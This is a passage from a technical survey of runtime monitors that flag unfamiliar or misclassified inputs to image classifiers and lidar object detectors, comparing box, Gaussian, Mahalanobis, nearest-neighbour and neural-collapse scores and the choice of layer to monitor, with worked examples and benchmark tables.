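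To build the monitor, engineers run the training images through the finished network and keep the activation vectors of the images it classifies correctly. They then sort the vectors of each class into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The algorithm needs to know k in advance. The engineers therefore start with one cluster and add more until a further cluster reduces the total squared distance to the centres by less than a chosen fraction, τ. Each cluster gets the smallest box that contains it:

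box = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [l_d, u_d]

where d is the number of neurons, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest activations of neuron i in the cluster. In service, the monitor looks up the boxes of the class that the network has chosen. It accepts the decision if the new vector lies inside at least one of them and rejects it otherwise.

In the invented car-and-truck network, the car class has the box [1.6, 2.4] × [0, 0] × [0.8, 1.2] × [0, 0] when it is given a single cluster. The table shows the results of checking two inputs against this box: the scooter B, and input C, which has the same logits as an ordinary car.

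| Neuron | Car box | B, a scooter | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.6, outside | 2.5, outside |
| 2 | 0 | 0, inside | 0.5, outside |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0, outside | 0, outside |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2, outside | 0, inside |

One neuron outside its range is enough for a rejection, and both inputs have three.

The monitor always accepts the images it was built from. Henzinger and colleagues also consider an ideal case, in which the boxes are so large that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Every warning would then be genuine. Nobody can confirm that real boxes have reached this state, but the idea helps to diagnose false alarms. If the vector that caused a false alarm lies just outside a box, the box is probably too tight. If it lies far outside, the training data probably lacked images of that kind.

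A box needs the same amount of memory no matter how many images went into it, and a check takes at most two comparisons per neuron. Engineers can extend a box with new images one at a time, without keeping the old ones.

### The experiments of 2019

To simulate novel classes, Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on only the first k classes of a dataset, built the monitor from the same training images, and tested both on images of all the classes. They repeated this for values of k from two upward. The times below are averages on a laptop, with several layers monitored.

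| Dataset | Classes | Test accuracy on known classes | Clustering | Building the boxes | Monitoring the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 99% | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s for 10,000 images |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 91–99% | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s for 10,000 images |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 10 | 71–95% | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s for 10,000 images |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 88–97% | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s for 12,630 images |

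Henzinger and colleagues compared the boxes with two softmax thresholds, 0.9 and 0.99, and with the on/off patterns of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka. The softmax thresholds performed poorly when the network knew only a few classes. Because confidence cannot fall below 1/n with n classes, they raised the thresholds (from 0.9 to 0.95 for two classes), but the results were still poor because softmax outputs could look similar for known and unknown classes. When a network that knew three kinds of clothing was shown a fourth, its outputs mostly ruled out one or two of the three classes completely, just as they did for familiar clothing.

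The on/off monitor could handle a last hidden layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory, at 8 gigabytes, on one of 84. (Its designers had monitored only a quarter of the neurons in a layer of that size.) On the digits, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run for one layer. The boxes took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to run for four layers, but that build time excludes clustering. With clustering included, the boxes took longer to build than the on/off monitor, so they were faster only when running.

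In another version of the experiment, Henzinger and colleagues also used test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, while the number of correct warnings often barely changed. The original boxes were evidently a little too small and could be enlarged without taking in many novel images. The traffic signs had the least data, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so for them the monitor used coarser clusters and boxes enlarged by 10%.

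The count of correct warnings includes every wrong decision that the monitor rejected, whether the image came from a withheld class or from a known class that the network confused with another. The results therefore do not show how well boxes detect errors on images from known classes.

Enlarging the boxes works like raising γ in a pattern monitor. With five known and five unknown digits, an enlargement of 9% was enough to remove all false alarms on the test images. But a percentage enlargement doesn't widen a range of zero width. In the invented network, a 10% enlargement extends neuron 1's range to [1.56, 2.44] but leaves neuron 4's at [0, 0], so the monitor would still reject an ordinary car with an activation of 0.01 at neuron 4. Adding a fixed margin to each side avoids this.

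Henzinger and colleagues also tested which layers to watch. On the MNIST digits, they monitored each of the last three hidden layers alone, every pair, and all three together, accepting a decision only if the monitor at every watched layer accepted it. Adding a layer can only add warnings, and most of the added warnings were correct. When the network had been trained on many of the digits, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was precise enough. When it had been trained on few, combinations of layers detected more unknown digits than any single layer. A possible reason is that a network trained to tell only two digits apart may not learn most of what distinguishes the other eight. This test covered only MNIST, the easiest of the four datasets.

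### Boxes for wrong decisions

The original monitor discards the training images that the network misclassifies. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses them to give each class a second set of boxes, the "wrong" boxes, built from images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts a vector that lies only in a "correct" box, reports "uncertain" if the vector lies in both a "correct" and a "wrong" box, and rejects it in all other cases.

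Suppose the invented network mistook two training trucks for cars, with activations (2.2, 0, 0.9, 0) and (2.6, 0.4, 1.1, 0). The "wrong" box for cars is then [2.2, 2.6] × [0, 0.4] × [0.9, 1.1] × [0, 0]. Car A, at (2, 0, 1, 0), lies only in the "correct" box, so the monitor accepts it. An input at (2.3, 0, 1, 0) lies in both boxes, so the monitor returns "uncertain", whereas the original monitor would have accepted it. Adding the "wrong" boxes changes some verdicts from acceptance to "uncertain", but every input that the original monitor rejected is still rejected.

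Many "uncertain" answers can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. To tell which, Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space the clustering has removed. They draw one large box around all the vectors of a class, divide it into equal cells and calculate the share of cells that the smaller cluster boxes touch. In their example, five points in two dimensions give a 5 × 5 grid. One cluster box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 7/25 = 0.28. If finer clusters reduce the coverage and the "uncertain" answers disappear, the original boxes were too coarse.

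Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but many monitors missed a large number of the clothing images. Monitors with finer clusters caught more of them, but if the clusters are too fine, each contains a single vector and its box accepts nothing else. The best setting differed between classes, and the best layer differed between tasks. For digits, the best layer was usually the output layer. When they repeated the experiment with a clothing classifier, it was mostly a layer two steps before the last hidden layer. They know of no general rule for predicting the best layer.

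An accurate network also makes few errors from which to build the "wrong" boxes. This network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors across ten classes.

### Typical ranges instead of extreme ones

A single odd training image can stretch a box permanently. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, avoid this by recording each neuron's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each class. Neuron i votes to accept a new input if

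μᵢ − 2σᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ μᵢ + 2σᵢ

If the neuron's values follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, this range contains about 95% of them. The monitor rejects the input if too few neurons have values within their ranges, so one neuron outside its range is no longer enough to cause a rejection.

For the three recorded cars, the ranges are [1.35, 2.65] for neuron 1, [0.67, 1.33] for neuron 3 and zero for the other two. Each recorded car gets four votes. The scooter gets two, from neurons 1 and 2, so a monitor that requires three votes rejects it.

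Hashemi and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiments with both monitors, setting the number of required votes so that the two had similar false alarm rates. The voting monitor's detection rate was usually equal or higher, and clearly higher on CIFAR10. Plots of individual neurons showed that the normal distribution fitted some neurons' values well and others only roughly.

They also compared layers on the digits. Layer 8 in the table is the last hidden layer. The false alarm figure is the share of warnings that were mistaken, which differs from the false alarm rate defined earlier.

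| Layers watched | Warnings that were false | Unknown digits detected |
|---|---|---|
| Only 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Only 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| Only 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| Only 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 7 and 8 | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

The last hidden layer was the best single layer to monitor, by half a percentage point. Adding the two layers before it detected another 6% of the unknown digits, and adding layer 5 mostly increased false alarms.

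### Unusual combinations of values

Boxes and votes both check each neuron separately. In the recorded cars, neuron 3 falls as neuron 1 rises, with (neuron 1, neuron 3) values of (1.6, 1.2), (2, 1) and (2.4, 0.8). An input D with activations (2.4, 0, 1.2, 0) has both values within the recorded ranges, so the box monitor accepts it, although no recorded car had high values on both neurons at once.

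More clusters would help, because smaller boxes leave less empty space. Henzinger and colleagues also tried a tighter shape, the octagon, which also limits the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The sum of neurons 1 and 3 is between 2.8 and 3.2 for the recorded cars but 3.6 for D, so an octagon would exclude D. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the layer's width and exceeds two million for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. On the digits, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more and raised fewer false alarms. Balls, which allow the same distance in every direction, were too coarse to be useful because neurons differ in their range of values.

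Mahalanobis distance takes a ball and stretches it to fit the data. It measures how far a vector lies from a class mean relative to the usual spread in that direction:

d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies around its class mean and how the neurons vary together. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. Kim and Yoon describe the standard monitor of this kind, which dates from 2018. It pools the deviations of all classes into one matrix Σ and uses the distance to the nearest class mean as its score. Using a single matrix assumes that every class has the same spread, but in real networks hard classes are more spread out.

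The three cars lie exactly on a line, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, use a common remedy and add a constant to each entry on the diagonal of the matrix. A very large constant would drown out the recorded spread and bring back ordinary distance. With a constant of 0.01, the results for the car class are:

| Input | In the car box? | Ordinary distance to the car mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
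|---|---|---|---|
| Training car 1 (and A) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Training cars 2 and 3 | yes | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| D, unusual combination | yes | 0.45 | 13.3 |
| B, a scooter | no | 1.18 | 50.0 |
| C | no | 1.22 | 75.6 |

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance detects the scooter, which is 1.18 from the mean, while the training cars are at most 0.45 from it. It cannot separate D from training cars 2 and 3, because all three are equally far from the mean. Mahalanobis distance separates them because D differs from the mean in a direction in which the training cars did not vary.

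Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The monitor stores training vectors and measures how far the new vector lies from the k-th closest of them. In the version that Kim and Yoon tested, it first divides every vector by its length, so that only the direction counts:

distance = 1 − ĥ · ẑ_k

where ĥ is the new vector and ẑ_k its k-th nearest neighbour, both scaled to length 1. With k = 1, the scooter's distance is 0.054. No recorded car is more than 0.016 from its nearest neighbour. The price is a larger store and a search for every input, though Kim and Yoon kept only a random 1% of the training images.

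Dividing by length, a step introduced in *Mahalanobis++*, also greatly improves Mahalanobis distance on some networks. In Kim and Yoon's tests on ImageNet, it raised the average AUROC from 0.665 to 0.871 on a ResNet-50, but only from 0.871 to 0.879 on the image classifier ViT-B. However, it also discards information. D is exactly 1.2 times the vector of training car 1, so dividing each by its length makes them identical and removes the evidence against D.

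Rajasekaran and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information with COMBOOD, which adds two scores, one from the nearest-neighbour distance in the last hidden layer and one from a Mahalanobis distance computed on the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. These extremes carry information about magnitude and about earlier layers. On classes unlike the training data, COMBOOD raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours alone from 0.930 to 0.946 for CIFAR10 and from 0.824 to 0.859 for CIFAR100. On similar classes, it raised the AUROC by about 0.005 for CIFAR10 but lowered it from 0.802 to 0.788 for CIFAR100.

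### Scores built on neural collapse

Training vectors tend to gather at equally spaced class means, a pattern called neural collapse. This pattern gives a more specific idea of what a familiar vector should look like, and three scores use it in different ways.

NECO, from Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measures what share of a vector's length lies in the directions that account for most of the training activations:

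NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

where P projects h onto these principal directions. ViM measures the part of the vector that P leaves out, so for the same directions NECO contains the same information as ViM's residual divided by the vector's length.

To support the NECO score, Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR10 and, at intervals during training, fed them images from CIFAR100 and images of house numbers. Over time, the average vector of these unfamiliar images became nearly perpendicular to the class means. They prove that if this and the collapse hold, the average unfamiliar vector has a NECO score of zero and familiar vectors do not. The proof does not cover individual unfamiliar images, whose vectors can point in many directions and still have such an average.

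With one principal direction, the recorded cars in the invented network score between 0.98 and 1.00, the scooter scores 0.90 and C scores 0.88. For transformers such as ViT, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the score by the largest logit. That would be a mistake here, because the scooter's large logit raises its product to 3.32, above training car 2's 2.94.

On real networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, the product had an average FPR95 of 27.5% on a ViT, compared with 33.1% for the largest logit alone. On SwinV2, another transformer, it had 59.2% compared with 67.2%. ViM, the next best method on the ViT, had 29.5%. NECO did worse than softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR10 images with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR100, with an AUROC of 0.703 compared with 0.754. Ben Ammar and colleagues also report limitations on DeiT, a transformer that learns partly from a teacher network.

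The second score compares the vector with the output weights. If the training vectors of a class collapse to their mean, and the weights align with that mean, then h − μ_G must point in the same direction as w_c, the weights of the predicted class (μ_G is the average of all training vectors). Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, therefore compute

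proximity = w_c · (h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖

This is the cosine of the angle between the two, multiplied by the length of w_c. The method uses an angle because a distance would require the exact ratio between the lengths of the activations and the weights, which is hard to estimate when training stops before full collapse.

If the average truck in the invented network is the mirror image of the average car, (0, 2, 1, 0), the global mean is (1, 1, 1, 0). The recorded cars then have proximities of 1.27 to 1.44, while the scooter has 1.03 and C has 1.07.

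Liu and Qin add a second term, α times the sum of the absolute activations, because widely spaced class means have to lie far from the origin, while unfamiliar vectors need not. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this term raised the score's AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886 and that of nearest neighbours from 0.824 to 0.864. On a CIFAR10 classifier, it left the score's AUROC unchanged at 0.905, compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence and 0.922 for nearest neighbours. The score's main attraction is its speed. It took 6.84 milliseconds per ImageNet image, within 0.01 milliseconds of softmax confidence, while nearest neighbours took 10.31.

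MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's method, looks at the distances to all the class means instead of only the nearest. Under full collapse, a familiar vector is at distance zero from its own class mean and at the same distance K from all the others. Of its C squared distances, one is 0 and the rest are K², which gives them the variance

(C − 1)K⁴/C² 

With three classes and K² = 3, the squared distances are 0, 3 and 3 and their variance is 2. A vector at the centre of the triangle has squared distances of 1, 1 and 1, with no variance at all. MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis score, after dividing the vectors by their length:

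score = −min_c d_c(ĥ) + α · Var_c[d_c(ĥ)]

A higher score means a more familiar input. Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the variance term raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886 and cut FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance term only works as a supplement, since variance alone had an AUROC of 0.599. Adding it raised the AUROC by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and on the transformer Swin-B but by 0.003 on ViT-B, whose last hidden layer is too small to space 1,000 classes equally.

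Kim and Yoon prove that familiar vectors have higher variance than unfamiliar ones if the unfamiliar ones are at a wide enough angle to every class mean. This condition describes the easy cases, but the measured gain was largest on the two sets of novel classes that resemble ImageNet classes, and there was no gain on textures. A second proof covers all unfamiliar vectors but assumes that familiar ones always lie in the space spanned by the class means, which Kim and Yoon call an idealized limit.

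### Which score leads

Kim and Yoon (2026) compared most of these scores on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives average AUROC, with the best of the listed scores in each column in bold. The first three columns are for ImageNet classifiers, and the last two are for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. "Proximity" is Liu and Qin's score with a filter for short vectors.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
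|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.787 |
| Energy score | 0.841 | 0.643 | 0.724 | 0.901 | 0.803 |
| SCALE | **0.904** | 0.636 | 0.686 | 0.866 | 0.814 |
| ViM | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.792 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.838 | **0.918** | 0.784 |
| Proximity | 0.882 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.904 | 0.814 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.665 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.669 |
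| Mahalanobis++ | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.828 |
| MahaVar | 0.882 | **0.895** | **0.882** | 0.911 | **0.838** |

No score is the best in all five columns. MahaVar comes closest, ranking first in three with no bad result in the other two. SCALE, which rescales the activations before computing the energy score, is the best for the ResNet-50 but one of the worst for the two transformers. The ranking also depends on the measure. On CIFAR10, nearest neighbours have the highest AUROC, but the energy score has the lowest FPR95, at 39.8% against 45.7% for nearest neighbours.

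A detector's results can differ widely even between networks of the same type. Liu and Qin tested SCALE on a ViT and found an average AUROC of 0.941, the highest in their comparison. Kim and Yoon found 0.686 using a ViT of the same size and the same five sets of unfamiliar images. The two teams used differently trained networks and chose their settings on different validation images, and either difference could explain the gap. A published ranking for "ViT" is therefore weak evidence of how detectors will rank on a particular ViT.

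Tuning may have inflated all the results somewhat. Kim and Yoon chose the settings for the ImageNet networks, including MahaVar's α, on held-out images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets.

The averages also obscure how hard it is to detect novel classes that resemble familiar ones. On SSB-Hard, whose novel classes were chosen to resemble those of ImageNet, MahaVar had the lowest average FPR95 of all the methods across the three networks, at 75.9%. A monitor set to accept 95% of familiar images would therefore also accept about three in four of the novel ones.

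## What is lost before the last hidden layer, and what earlier layers add

Most of the monitors described so far read only the last hidden layer, so they give the same verdict on any two inputs that produce the same activations h in that layer. A better distance measure or a larger training record cannot change this. The two inputs also get the same logits. For example, if a scooter produces the same activations as an ordinary car, the network classifies both as cars. The monitor then either accepts both and misses the error on the scooter, or rejects both and raises a false alarm on the car.

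This could happen in the invented car-and-truck network if neuron 1 of the last hidden layer computes ReLU(u + v), where u and v are neurons in the layer before it. Suppose u responds to car wheels and v to scooter wheels. A car with u = 2 and v = 0 gives neuron 1 the value 2, and so does a scooter with u = 0 and v = 2. If the other three neurons also have the same values for both inputs, both produce the activations (2, 0, 1, 0) in the last hidden layer. A monitor of the earlier layer could still separate them if v was zero for every recorded car.

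Addition, ReLU and pooling can each erase differences between inputs. ReLU turns sums of −0.1 and −5 into the same zero. Average pooling gives the same result for a channel with the value 1 at all 49 positions of a 7 × 7 grid as for one with the value 49 at a single position and 0 elsewhere.

Strictly, the argument covers only inputs with identical activations, and two photographs will hardly ever agree in all 2,048 features of ResNet-50. A statistical version is more useful. Let P be the distribution of h for familiar inputs that the network classifies correctly, and Q the distribution for strange inputs. Every monitor of h then satisfies

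detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one region. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.6, for example, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% can detect at most 65% of the strange inputs.

Like mutual information, this distance can only stay the same or shrink from layer to layer, so the best possible monitor of an earlier layer is at least as good as the best possible monitor of h. Real monitors are far from the best possible because they use simple scores and limited data, and an earlier layer also responds to many differences unrelated to the decision. Only experiments can show how much information the later layers discard and whether a practical monitor of an earlier layer can use it.

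### The tunnel effect

In some networks, the later layers discard much of the information. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) divide a trained image classifier into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the activations and add little accuracy. They trained a linear probe on every layer and placed the boundary at the first layer where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

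| Network | Layers | Tunnel starts, CIFAR10 | Tunnel starts, CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | layer 4 | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

Making the fully connected network deeper did not move the start of the tunnel. The extra layers only made the tunnel longer.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured the compression by numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary noticeably. They counted the singular values of the covariance matrix that were larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This resembles neural collapse but extends over many layers. In ResNet-34, the rank stayed higher and fell less steadily.

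They then tested how the compression affects classes the networks had not been trained on. They took networks trained on CIFAR10 and trained new probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR100. In most cases, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate. Inside the tunnel, accuracy on the new classes fell together with the rank.

This result concerns transfer, the usefulness of a layer for a new task. The probe has to distinguish new classes from each other, while a monitor has to distinguish them from the familiar ones. If a tunnel sent every new image to one point far from all the class means, the probe would fail completely but a monitor would work perfectly. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) mentions later work in which the degree of collapse controls a trade-off between detection and transfer. A long tunnel is therefore a reason to test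 earlier layers, but it does not prove that the last hidden layer is bad for monitoring.

The tunnel also depends heavily on how engineers build and train the network. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and 8,604 probes to find out which choices matter. They object to locating the tunnel by accuracy on familiar classes. In one of their networks, that accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their own measure is

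share retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

where both probes work on a new dataset. If the best layer allows 60% accuracy and the last hidden layer 45%, the network retains 75%.

| Comparison | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Without and with data augmentation | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| VGG with and without max pooling in its first two stages | 64.9% → 84.4% |
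| VGG with 11 and with 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| 11-layer VGG and ResNet-34, which has over twice as many parameters per training image | 87.2% → 62.8% |

The final comparison also changes the type of network, so the number of parameters may not explain the whole drop. The number of classes had the largest effect on this measure. Dividing a fixed set of 10,000 training images into more classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding more images per class had much less effect. Higher image resolution also weakened it.

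Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% and only four had practically no tunnel. But most of these networks were trained on 100 classes or fewer. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Experiments on CIFAR10 can therefore exaggerate how much a monitor would gain from earlier layers in a large network.

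### Layer comparisons in image classifiers

Gul and colleagues tested earlier layers directly for detection. Their method reads the final three stages of a network, where a stage is a large group of layers. In each stage ℓ, it averages every channel over the grid, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares this vector, ẑ_ℓ, with the mean direction p_{ℓ,c} of each class c. The score is the average similarity to the closest class:

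s = (1/3) Σ_ℓ max_c (ẑ_ℓ · p_{ℓ,c})

A low score indicates a strange input. The closest class can differ between stages, so an image may be closest to cars in one stage and trucks in the next without any penalty.

On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, using all three stages together gave a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 than using the deepest stage alone. Weighting the stages equally worked better than favouring the earliest, middle or deepest one. But the method's benefit depends on what the strange images look like. The table compares its AUROC with that of softmax confidence.

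| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 0.888 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | House numbers | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | House numbers | 0.729 | 0.955 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.757 | 0.676 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | House numbers | 0.798 | 0.963 |

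The method detected house numbers very well, and these look very different from the training photographs. When the unfamiliar images were similar small photographs of other objects, it did slightly worse than softmax confidence on ResNet-18 and much worse on this DenseNet. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.961 for textures, but only from 0.775 to 0.777 for photographs of places.

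The comparisons with rival methods on ImageNet are less reliable. Gul and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.266 for ReAct on a ResNet-50, which is far worse than guessing. Hassan and colleagues measured 0.933 for ReAct on the same type of network, with unfamiliar images from the same four sources. The two teams may have used differently trained networks. The comparison between three stages and one does not depend on the rival methods' results, so it is better evidence for reading several layers.

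Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared layers in seven kinds of pretrained vision model, including CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a car", and turning the similarities into softmax confidence. Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed this confidence at every layer by applying the model's final step to the intermediate activations.

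The final layer of the image encoder was usually the best single layer. Early layers did poorly on their own, and the few intermediate layers that beat the final one did so by small and inconsistent margins. Averaging the confidence over several layers was more successful, at least for some versions of CLIP. These are the average FPR95 values with ImageNet as the familiar data:

| CLIP image encoder | Final layer only | Average of selected layers |
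|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

The method selects layers without using any strange images. It tries many combinations, each including the final layer, on unlabelled familiar images and keeps the one whose scores are most concentrated (lowest entropy). Random combinations did about as well on average, but their results varied much more. With ViT-B/16, even a good selection cut the FPR95 on textures from 57.3% to 25.5% but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene photographs.

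Outside CLIP, averaging improved detection moderately for two models trained without labels and hardly at all for a ViT trained with labels. In the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, combining many layers made detection worse. Meza De la Jara and colleagues link these differences to how the layers relate to each other. In the smaller CLIP models, layers have considerably different activations but often predict the same class, so each can add something to the others. In the ViT trained with labels, neighbouring layers are more redundant, and the earlier ones assign almost equal confidence to all classes.

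Two papers from September 2026 build on this work. *Not All Layers Are Equal* chooses which of CLIP's layers to use for each image, because a fixed average over layers cannot adapt to the image. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* finds that, in a medical relative of CLIP, the final layer is not the best and the useful depth varies with the type of image.

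Hassan and colleagues, by contrast, found little of use in the earlier stages. Their method, Catalyst, reads the grid of values in each channel just before the pooling step that produces h. It computes one statistic f per channel (the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum), clips it at a threshold c and adds up the results:

γ = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, c)

The new score is the energy score multiplied by γ. In a ResNet-50, γ values computed from any one of the first three stages overlapped heavily between familiar and strange images. The final stage separated the two groups best, as it did for every dataset and architecture tested. The proposed explanation is that early layers respond to edges, textures and patches of colour, which occur in all natural images.

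Catalyst also gives a measure of what pooling discards. Pooling keeps the mean of each channel as an activation in h, but a monitor of h cannot recover the maximum. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 35.5%, which Catalyst reduced to 24.9% with the means and 16.6% with the maxima. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the means did slightly better, with 28.4% against 29.9% for the maxima.

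### Early layers in object detectors

Some of the clearest results in favour of earlier layers come from object detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) monitored two such detectors, PointPillars on the Kitti driving data and CenterPoint on the NuScenes data. In both, a group of layers called the backbone extracts features, and a further part of the network turns them into boxes around objects, so the final backbone layer is close to the output but is not the last hidden layer.

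The monitor is a second neural network, a ResNet-18. It learns from labelled scans to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object, so it targets failures rather than unfamiliar inputs. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a separate version for each source of activations:

| What the monitor reads | AUROC, Kitti | AUROC, NuScenes | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed laser points, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
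| Middle backbone layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Final backbone layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three joined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms |

Both earlier sources gave better results than the final backbone layer. One possible reason is that laser scans are sparse. Fewer than 1% of the activations were above zero, and a distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser points, which later layers could easily lose as they reduce the resolution. The earlier sources' advantage may therefore come as much from their finer grids as from their position in the network. Finer grids also take more computation, so the monitor for the processed laser points is about six times slower than the one for the final backbone layer.

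*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) confirms the order of the layers with a newer monitor for CenterPoint that processes them much more simply. The monitor reduces each channel to five statistics and tracks them over four successive scans. The AUROC was 0.661 for the early block of the backbone, 0.694 for the middle block and 0.637 for a later layer, called the neck. The early and middle blocks together reached 0.704, the best of all seven possible combinations. Even this monitor is far from usable alone, because catching 95% of the scans with a missed object meant rejecting 76% of the scans without one.

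TRIM's AUROC values are much lower than those from 2024, but the two experiments define a missed object differently. TRIM counts only road users in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car, and treats a detection as correct if its centre is within 3 metres of the object's centre.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from what each monitor computes from a layer. Catalyst adds up the channel statistics, so it ignores which channels are active. Suppose that a familiar image has the values (3, 1) in two channels and a strange one has (1, 3). Both sums are 4, so γ is the same for both images. The cosine similarity used by Gul and colleagues is only (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6, which separates them clearly. The overlap in the early stages of ResNet-50 shows that total activation there is uninformative, but the pattern of activation may still be useful.

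The 2024 lidar experiment tested this effect directly. One version of the monitor used only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the final backbone layer. Its AUROC was 0.600 on Kitti and 0.732 on NuScenes, compared with 0.804 and 0.892 for the version that used the full grids from the same layer. Choosing a different layer never changed the AUROC by more than 0.041. Using the full grids instead of summary statistics therefore made more difference than the choice of layer, although the two versions also used different kinds of network.

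The method in *Mysteries of the Deep* may underrate intermediate layers for a similar reason. It applies the model's final step to their activations, which that step never received in training. A middle layer may therefore perform poorly because of this mismatch, even if it contains the information a monitor needs. A score based on the layer's own activations on training data, such as the distance to class means, avoids this problem.

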